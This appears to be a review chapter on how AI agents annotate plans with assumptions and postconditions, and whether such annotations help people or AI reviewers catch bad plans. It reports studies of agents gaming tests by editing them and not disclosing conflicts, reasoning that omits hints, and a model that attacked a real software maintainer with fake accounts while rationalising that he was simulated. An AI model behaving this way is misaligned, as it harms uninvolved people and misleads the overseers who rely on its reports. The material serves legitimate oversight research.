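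GPT-4 wrote postconditions for 164 small Python problems. When the prompt asked for a postcondition about just one aspect of the code, 77% were correct, but the correct ones rejected only 52% of the faulty versions on average. Without that instruction, 63% were correct, and the correct ones rejected 85% on average. A model can therefore make its annotations more reliable by claiming less in them.

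The researchers also sorted 900 of the postconditions by kind. The most common kind, found in 47% of them, checked only the result's type, such as whether it was a whole number, and rejected 27% of the faulty versions. Checks that tied part of the result to an exact value rejected 89%, but appeared in only 18% of the postconditions.

The harder test used 525 real bugs from Java projects. To catch a bug, a postcondition had to fail on the faulty code and pass on the corrected code. Two models together wrote 33,600 postconditions, which caught 64 of the bugs (12%). Even with its better prompt, GPT-4 wrote correct postconditions for this code only 39% of the time. About a third of its postconditions compiled but were wrong, so a programmer without the corrected code would have had to investigate many false alarms.

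Models newer than GPT-4 show the same gap. *POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) tested models on 420 functions from 121 real projects and used a stricter standard. It counted a set of postconditions as complete only if the set was correct and rejected every faulty version of the function, about 24 on average. GPT-5's postconditions were correct 48% of the time and complete 26% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's were correct more often (63%) but complete less often (21%).

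Many of the incorrect postconditions misused the specification language. A short guide to its grammar fixed many errors but few of the gaps, raising Claude's figures to 81% correct and 28% complete. Zhang and Zhai examined 50 gaps and found that 78% came from constraining the function's result too loosely. Working from code alone, Claude wrote complete postconditions for 39% of functions with fewer than 20 lines, but only 8% of those with 40 or more.

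Passing a formal verifier is weak evidence of a specification's quality. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,936 Java specifications that a verifier had accepted, most of them written by language models. About 23% had no postcondition at all. Only 36% both held on most correct runs and rejected most wrong results.

Most of these models could read working code, but a planner has to annotate a step before it runs. The shop's agent may do worse on a loading program it has never seen, although its postconditions can be less detailed than a full specification.

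### Do models report what they know?

A weak postcondition isn't necessarily dishonest. To test candour, researchers need cases in which they know something that the model ought to mention. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises experiments at Anthropic in 2025 in which researchers added hints, such as a suggested answer, to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Models that learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

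Young repeated the test on 12 open models and found rates from 40% to 90%. The choice of model mattered more than its size. A keyword search also found acknowledgements in about 88% of the models' reasoning but only 29% of their final answers. The 29% figure is more relevant to an owner who sees only the finished annotation. It doesn't prove concealment, though, because an answer to a multiple-choice question doesn't normally list everything that led to it. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 13 percentage points apart.

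In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) tested the report that a coding agent submits with its work, which is closer to a plan annotation. They wrote 20 small tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. For instance, one specification asked for a palindrome checker that ignores punctuation, but a test expected it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". The agent had to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, and the task would be accepted only if every test passed. An honest agent could not meet all these conditions, but it could report the conflict.

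GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.7-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in 86%, 69% and 65% of runs, either by editing the test or by writing code that made an exception for it. They recognised the conflict in their reasoning in 95% of cases but clearly disclosed it in 27%. Two Claude models never cheated. A note that a human auditor would review every change had no reliable effect.

Unclear instructions may explain much of the cheating. When Ozer and Nti added one sentence saying that the specification took priority, there was no cheating in 280 runs across seven models. The failure to disclose is harder to excuse, because an agent that can't tell which instruction matters more has more reason to mention the conflict.

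Asking the agents beforehand would not have helped much. When Ozer and Nti described similar dilemmas to GPT-5.6 Sol and asked what it would do, it never endorsed a shortcut. So if the shop's owner asks the agent whether it would ever skip the record count, a "no" is poor evidence of what it will do during the run.

### When a model contradicts itself

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, investigated a case in which a model acted on a false assumption. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 was attempting a hacking exercise for AISI and tried to get in through a real software project. It submitted malicious code and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. Mythos 5 referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise, but the maintainer was a real person who was not involved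 in it.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation with simulated tools. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary, and the researchers edited that summary just before the attack. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was real and had no connection to the test. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

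After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. With an added section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't attack, but it mentioned more often in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

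This doesn't fit neatly into any of the three kinds of failure. Mythos 5 could reach the right answer from the information in its summary, but it often didn't consider the question while it worked. Across the models that attacked, the share of attacking runs with any explicit reasoning about real-world harm ranged from 11% to 57%.

The models often gave bad reasons. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that it comes from training that favours finishing tasks, though they acknowledge that their evidence for this is indirect.

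An assumption with a reason attached can therefore be worse than one without, because the reason may reassure a reviewer. Anthropic found that its monitor would probably have missed a similar incident because the model's reasoning seemed to justify its actions. In the OVERACT tests, agents that had to justify their tool calls made slightly more unnecessary calls.

The shop's owner could ask a fresh copy of the model, one that isn't doing the job, "Is this the live database?" The timing of the question seems to matter, because Mythos 5 said more often that the maintainer was simulated as it got further into its task. But a correct answer won't necessarily change what the working agent does, so the owner or a program has to act on it.

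### Training models to confess

*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes how OpenAI researchers trained models to write a confession after the main answer. They rewarded honest confessions separately from the task, so admitting to a shortcut didn't lower the model's score for the answer. The confessions missed few cases of misbehaviour. Other researchers trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions, and found that the models then also admitted to hidden harmful goals that researchers had given them as a test.

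*Split Personality Training* puts the honest reporter in a small set of extra weights that stay off while the model does its main task. Training the reporter therefore can't change how the model does that task, whereas OpenAI's method adjusts the same weights for both the task and the reporting.

These results are encouraging for reports written after a run. An annotation written beforehand is a harder case, because the owner uses it to decide whether to approve the plan. If the agent admits that it hasn't checked the backup, the owner may well choose another plan. To copy OpenAI's method, a developer would have to reward the admission even when the owner rejects the plan. A model can also confess only to problems it has recognised, so confessions wouldn't help if the agent mistook a live database for the test one.

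### Choosing plans by their annotations

Even honest planners can produce misleading annotations if somebody chooses between plans by how good the annotations look. Let q be a plan's real quality and e the error in the reviewer's impression of it, so that the plan appears to have quality

s = q + e.

Picking the plan with the highest s favours good plans, but it also favours flattering errors, much as the lowest of several bids tends to come from a contractor who underestimated the job. If q and e are independent and normally distributed, the share of the winner's apparent lead over the average plan that comes from error is, on average,

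σ<sub>e</sub>² / (σ<sub>q</sub>² + σ<sub>e</sub>²),

where σ<sub>q</sub> and σ<sub>e</sub> are the standard deviations of q and e. If the two are equal, half of the lead is error. That is tolerable, because the other half is real and the owner still gets a better plan than average.

A few bad plans with annotations that look perfect are more dangerous. Suppose one plan in 200 is of this kind. If the agent proposes three plans, the chance that at least one is bad in this way is 1.5%. With 100 proposals it is 39%, and with 500 it is 92%. Such a plan looks best whenever it appears, so considering more proposals makes the agent more likely to choose a bad one. Drexler's advice to reject poorly explained plans is sensible, but it also favors plans whose annotations look good.

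This can happen without dishonesty, as Misu and colleagues' results for Houdini show. Houdini, an older program that doesn't use a language model, generates annotations from templates and deletes those that the verifier disproves. The verifier never disproves a precondition, so contradictory preconditions accumulate. In 91% of Houdini's accepted specifications that had a postcondition, the preconditions excluded every valid input, so the postcondition never had to hold. On one benchmark, the verifier accepted 94% of Houdini's specifications, more than for any language model, but only 2% were adequate.

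The AI alignment researcher Alex Turner made a stronger version of the argument in 2022, about agents whose goal is to find plans that an evaluator rates highly. Such an agent has a reason to search for plans that the evaluator will misjudge, rather than just finding them by luck, and the more capable it is, the more of them it will find. Turner preferred to aim for agents that care about the result itself. Somebody who wants a high score from a garden inspector might paint the leaves green, which somebody who wants a healthy garden has no reason to do.

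One reply was that the evaluator only has to correctly judge the plans it receives, and that tools for reading a model's internal workings could reveal why the planner expected a high rating. Defenders of Turner's view answered that people would then depend on a restraint that the agent has no motive to preserve, and that anyone with tools that good could use them to give the agent better goals. Critics responded that people often can't specify which goals an agent should have, and may prefer it to follow a process they approve of, such as doing some scientific research and nothing else. The critics thought evaluated plans suited this better. In one exchange, both sides agreed that it wasn't obvious which approach was more promising, though each kept its preference.

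Turner's argument applies most strongly when the evaluator has only the planner's text to go on. If the shop's owner picks the plan with the most convincing paragraph about backups, a capable planner can win by writing well. If the owner instead chooses by running a trial restore of each plan's backup, the planner has to supply a working backup or fake the restore, which is much harder than writing a convincing paragraph.

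### Letting something else write or test the annotations

The clearest alternative is to take annotations from a source other than the planner. For example, *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* takes preconditions from the tools' definitions, and Weng and colleagues had one agent derive the conditions for a piece of code without seeing the code.

A developer can also leave the writing to the agent and let an independent program test the result. Misu and colleagues gave three coding agents a program that scored their specifications for correctness and strength, using tests built from a working version of the code. They then judged the final specifications on other tests that the agents never saw:

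| Agent | Adequate on the easier benchmark, without scores | With scores | Adequate on the harder benchmark, without scores | With scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 52% | 62% | 23% | 28% |
| Codex | 60% | 75% | 25% | 41% |
| VeriAct | 57% | 63% | 25% | 28% |

All six figures rose, and three of the increases were clearly larger than chance would explain. With the scores, however, the share of Claude Code's specifications that passed the verifier fell from 86% to 74% on the easier benchmark and from 68% to 45% on the harder one, because a stronger postcondition is harder to prove. The shop has no working version of the move to build the tests from, but the owner could build some from a trial run on a hundred records.

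*SpecRL* (2026) uses this kind of score as a reward in training. A language model proposes plausible wrong outputs, such as a number off by one, and a specification scores higher if it rejects more of them. This discourages weak annotations, but it tests them only against errors the model can generate.

That limit matters because separate models may share blind spots. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether the maintainer was real, every model they analysed, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, gave some of the same invalid justifications. Endres and colleagues' results also suggest shared blind spots. GPT-4's simpler postconditions rejected 40% of the faults that another model had made by accident, compared with 52% when the set also included faults that the model had planted on request. This may be because planted faults are cruder, or because language models overlook the kinds of mistake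 that language models make.

Suppose the shop's planner misses 20% of the important assumptions, and a separate reviewer also misses 20%. If their errors are independent, 4% of the assumptions are missed by both. If their errors are correlated, so that the reviewer misses 70% of what the planner missed, that figure rises to 14%.

A reviewer that works differently probably helps more than another language model. Endres and colleagues compared their method with TOGA, a neural network that predicts what a test should expect and relies on an automatic test generator. Together the two methods caught 101 bugs, but both caught only five of them. One reason is that TOGA mostly found code that crashed or should have stopped with an error, and the postconditions didn't cover those cases.

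### Scoring past declarations

An owner who uses the same agent often can also keep a record of what it declared and what happened. The agent would attach a probability to each assumption, and the owner could score it with the Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts. If the agent states probability p, the penalty is (1 − p)² when the assumption turns out true and p² when it turns out false. An agent whose real confidence is c then expects a penalty of

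c(1 − p)² + (1 − c)p²,

which is smallest when p = c. Suppose the agent is 70% confident that the old database will stay frozen. Stating 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.21, and stating 95% gives 0.27, so exaggerating costs it points.

The agent could still keep a perfect record by declaring only safe assumptions, such as "the server exists". To prevent this, the owner has to choose the questions the agent must answer, or also score how much each declaration rules out. Some important assumptions are almost never tested. For example, nobody learns that the backup was useless unless the move fails or somebody tries to restore it. Declarations attached to rejected plans never get a score.

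Most of the evidence for this remedy concerns estimates. The software professionals in Jørgensen and Teigen's experiment improved their ranges when they learned the true effort after each task, and past runs helped TokenCast correct its own ranges. The remedy should also work for assumptions if enough of them have clear outcomes.

### Relying on enforcement

Enforcement works whether the planner is ignorant, vague or dishonest. Järviniemi and colleagues likewise recommend test environments in which a model couldn't cause harm even if it tried. Enforcement also covers agents that write an accurate plan and then depart from it. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, agents that were free to deviate kept to the declared structure in 12% to 68% of runs, depending on the model and the task.

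The main limitation is that somebody has to know what to block, and a block can't establish whether a postcondition is strong enough or a backup works. But it can sometimes replace an assumption. If the shop gives the agent a login that works only on the test server, the agent can reach only test databases, and the owner no longer depends on it to recognise which database it is using.

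## Do annotations help people catch bad plans?

If an agent's login reaches only the test server, the shop's owner has one less thing to judge, but still has to decide whether to approve the rest of the plan. Annotations are meant to improve that decision. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which people checked an agent's finished answers, and some participants also saw a list of the agent's assumptions. They liked the list and it may have saved them time, but it didn't clearly help them catch more mistakes.

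### Noticing an assumption without a list

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. It shows the user an editable plan, then records every action in text and screenshots.

In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and checked its work using this ordinary record. One task was to calculate how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases the agent couldn't find the youth price and made up an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

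The agent also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed, one because the agent brought it up and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

This assumption would have been hard to list in advance. The aquarium's website has a box for residents to tick, and the agent left it empty. The Seattle Children's Museum's website shows all its prices on one page, and there the agent consistently assumed that the user was a resident. It seems to have done whatever was easier on each site. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think that many assumptions can't be predicted when the user reviews the plan, and that asking about every one during the run would be too much. The shop's agent would therefore have to keep adding to its list as it works.

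### Adding a list of requirements and assumptions

For the second study, the researchers wrote three kinds of summary by hand. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The "citation" summary was a short text with links to screenshots. The "specification" listed requirements for the answer as a checklist, along with assumptions (for example, that a museum membership didn't need to cover guests). Participants judged whether the agent's answer was correct, and could also open the full record before deciding.

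| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The 65% and 39% correspond to 15 and 9 of 23 judgements, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Each kind of summary also had its own three tasks, and the flowchart's may have been harder. Participants spent longer with the specification, and the extra time alone might have helped them.

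Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows the sequence of steps, which can be sensible even when the agent misreads a price in one of them. Two participants used the list of assumptions to find errors, and several praised it.

A diagram can still be better than nothing. In *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 20 people detected more errors with an editable graph of what an agent had done than without one. They caught errors mainly when they compared several sources of evidence.

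The third study was the best controlled. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. For four answers, they saw a copy of Magentic-UI's ordinary record. For the other four, the record also included requirements, assumptions, a short summary, highlighted evidence and links between them. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could search the web.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results, with a slight correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. For example, participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 41 seconds less with the new interface. Individual times typically varied by about 62 seconds, so g is roughly −41/62, or −0.65 after the correction.

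| Measure | Ordinary record | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to correctly reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Judgements that were correct | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The first two intervals include zero, so the new interface may have had no effect on speed or accuracy. The third interval only just excludes zero.

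The published averages also imply that participants rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from the right answers, two of which participants wrongly rejected with the ordinary record. The study therefore gives no sign that listing assumptions helped people catch mistakes, though it included too few judgements to rule out a moderate benefit. Participants could also redo the task in the browser, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces.

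The rise in confidence is worrying because people who feel sure are less likely to check further. The green ticks beside the requirements may partly explain the rise. They were based on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met also got a tick. One participant found the steps, requirements and assumptions all sensible and concluded that the results were correct. This is a mild case of misleading annotations, since nobody intended to mislead.

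The new interface changed several things at once, so the study can't isolate the effect of the assumptions. Two participants sensibly treated a short list as a warning that something was missing. Three disagreed with some of the assumptions and would have changed them, but the agent had already finished.

### Reviewing a plan before it runs

The main reason to be careful about applying these results to plans is that the participants judged finished work. They could compare an assumption with a screenshot of the page the agent had used. The shop's owner has to judge a plan before there is any result, which makes mistakes harder to spot. But a list of assumptions could be more useful at the planning stage, because the owner can correct a plan by changing a line, whereas a participant who rejected the aquarium answer would have had to run the task again.

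He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, studied plans before execution. They recruited 248 people online to work with an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. The agent's plans were good for three tasks and flawed for the other three. Participants were split into four groups by whether they could edit the plan and whether they could correct the agent while it carried the plan out. The plans listed steps and details but had no separate statements of assumptions, permissions or budgets.

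Most people trusted the flawed plans. In the two groups that couldn't edit, between 79% and 97% of participants expected a flawed plan to give the correct outcome. Letting people edit didn't make their trust any more accurate.

One flawed plan put two currency transactions into a single main step. The agent turned each main step into one action, so it would carry out only one of the transactions. A tutorial had explained this rule, and participants in the two editing groups had a button for splitting a step. Even so, only 10% and 13% of runs in those groups succeeded, and none did in the other two groups.

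Editing improved the currency plan a little, but it lowered the average quality of one other flawed plan and of all three good ones. On the alarm-setting task, where the original plan was correct, the success rate fell from around 92% to 79%. Participants who edited plans also reported more mental effort and frustration.

The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, a very old model, and a current one would probably avoid the mistake in the currency plan. People's response to a tidy, plausible plan is less likely to have changed. One participant wrote that they mostly kept the default plans because "they looked fine".

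For the currency plan, an expected effect might have been a more useful annotation than an assumption. If the plan had stated the balances that each step should produce, the agent or the user could have noticed after the first transaction that the second was missing. The assumption "This step assumes that the agent can make two transactions at once" would have identified the flaw, but a planner able to detect this problem would have split the step itself.

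He and colleagues suggest letting the agent simulate a run first, so that people can see both the plan and its results before deciding whether to step in. The shop's trial run on a hundred records could also serve this purpose.

People may also rely on a plan to predict what the agent will do. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, and found that planning with the agent was one of four ways they oversaw it. According to Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, these developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its later actions. This is risky if nothing enforces the plan, because agents then often deviate from it.

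### When the checks pass

The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed also treated passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured how well people do when code passes its tests but is wrong. Thirty-six participants each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. On two tasks the agent's code was correct, on two it visibly failed the tests, and on two it had a silent defect, which the tests didn't detect. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

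Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects that had a result. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they failed to fix a defect as when they fixed one.

Nearly everyone did some extra checking. The researchers traced how far it got:

| Stage | Silent defects that reached it, out of 71 |
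|---|---|
| The participant checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| The check concerned a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| The check produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| The participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| The participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes.

In one task, the code ignored refunds that it should have subtracted from a customer's charges. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example wouldn't.

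The largest loss was between the first and second rows, where people checked something but not the right thing. A good annotation could help by naming a result to test, such as "a full refund brings the balance to zero". A weak one could make matters worse, as the passing tests did. For example, the shop's owner may see that the record count is right and stop looking before finding the misplaced postcodes. Dissanayake and colleagues didn't test annotations, so both possibilities are guesses.

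Feedback seemed to help. After participants saw how their first three solutions had done, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks were better targeted, though not more frequent. Some of the improvement may have come from practice.

A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed a task with correct code in between. Those 11 cases came from just six people. If the effect is real, an owner who has just watched two steps succeed is less likely to catch a problem in the third.

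### How often do people approve?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, in real use, users approve 97% of the coding agent's requests for permission to take a single action but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval.

This suggests that people look harder at plans than at individual requests. Plans come up less often, and at a time when the user is already thinking about what the agent should do. But the figures don't show whether the rejected plans were bad or the approved ones were good. A user may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach, and the 97% may mostly reflect harmless requests.

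An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives a better idea of what people miss. Partway through each session, a research company replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Something similar may have happened to the Android users who stopped looking at permission lists.

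Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Adding a human reviewer would have stopped only six more, because the check had already blocked every other command that the testers refused.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had a reason to choose comparisons that favoured the check. The testers also worked in a test environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, and they would probably have been more careful with their own files. Still, they missed so many problems that greater care might not have been enough. Anthropic recommends that people keep reviewing high-stakes changes to production systems, which would include the shop's database move.

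The system should ask the owner for fewer decisions. An owner is likely to give one review of a plan and its permissions more attention than 60 separate requests, but that review can replace the requests only if the system then enforces the permissions in the plan.

### AI reviewers

A second AI system could review the plan before the owner sees it, since software doesn't get tired after 50 requests. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude was asked to set up read-only access to billing data and tried to use a role with full administrative control. An automated check detected the mismatch. An owner would want a reviewer to compare the task with the permission list in the same way, but one success doesn't show how reliable the check is.

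Finding unstated choices is harder. For one test in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the researchers deleted 484 requirements from the written descriptions of 100 software projects, but the code still followed them. Eight language models then had to identify the choices that were still in the code but no longer in the descriptions.

The models scored between 0.12 and 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards finding the missing requirements and penalises false reports. Sun and colleagues then gave them the same material in a more organised form. A program that used no language model had grouped pieces of the code by the condition under which something happens, the operation and its result, with links to the source. Seven of the eight models improved, and scores now ranged from 0.22 to 0.56.

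Condition, operation and result are close to precondition, step and expected effect, so this is some evidence that annotations help an AI reviewer. The evidence is indirect because the program derived the annotations from finished code, not from a planner's description of what it intended to do. The program also selected which parts of the code the models should read, and that selection alone might explain the gain.

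Sun and colleagues used the same method in a review system for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Before Codex carries out a plan, one of the system's reviews checks for important choices that neither the plan nor the user's request has settled. In the researchers' one worked example of this review, the plan measured both accuracy and recall (the share of relevant cases found) but didn't say which to prioritise. Codex asked the user, who chose accuracy. Codex hadn't asked this when it ran without the review system. The researchers didn't measure how often the review asks unnecessary questions or misses important ones.

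A good score on reviewing finished work also doesn't guarantee good reviews in advance. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested models on an agent's mistakes in a simulated online shop. In one test, a model read the record of a failed run and chose one action to replace. In the other, it saw each irreversible action, such as a refund, just before the agent took it, and could replace one without knowing whether the run would fail. The researchers then let the agent continue and measured how much the replacement improved its chance of success.

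GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at repairing failed runs afterwards but the weakest of five models at stepping in beforehand, where it scored 14.5 points lower on the same runs. A live reviewer first has to work out whether there is a mistake, which someone reviewing a failed run already knows. People may show the same gap, which is another reason not to assume that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' results carry over to plans.

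### The missing experiment

None of these experiments tested whether reviewers reject more bad plans before a run when the same plans are annotated. None varied the permission list or budget that people saw before approving a plan, and none gave annotated plans to AI reviewers. The experiments therefore don't show whether seeing a budget of "40 minutes and 15 dollars" would change an owner's decision, or whether a missing permission is easier to spot than a false assumption.

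The experiment wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers could write plans for jobs like the shop's database move and plant one flaw in half of them, such as a missing freeze or a budget that is far too small. Some reviewers would see only the steps, and others would also see one or more kinds of annotation. Another group could see extra text of the same length but unrelated to the flaw, much as the privilege-label experiment used response times. Agents should write the annotations, because the researchers' own would probably be too helpful. The researchers would have to count good plans rejected as well as bad plans caught, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every flaw.

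A study testing whether annotations help people catch bad plans would need far more judgements than the studies so far. Suppose reviewers catch 54% of bad plans without annotations, about the share of wrong answers that participants caught in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study, and annotations raise this to 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, researchers would need about 140 independent judgements of bad plans for each version, compared with 24 in the third study.

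The researchers should also record what reviewers do after approving a plan. If a neat list of assumptions makes the owner confident enough to skip the trial restore, the shop would be better off without the list.
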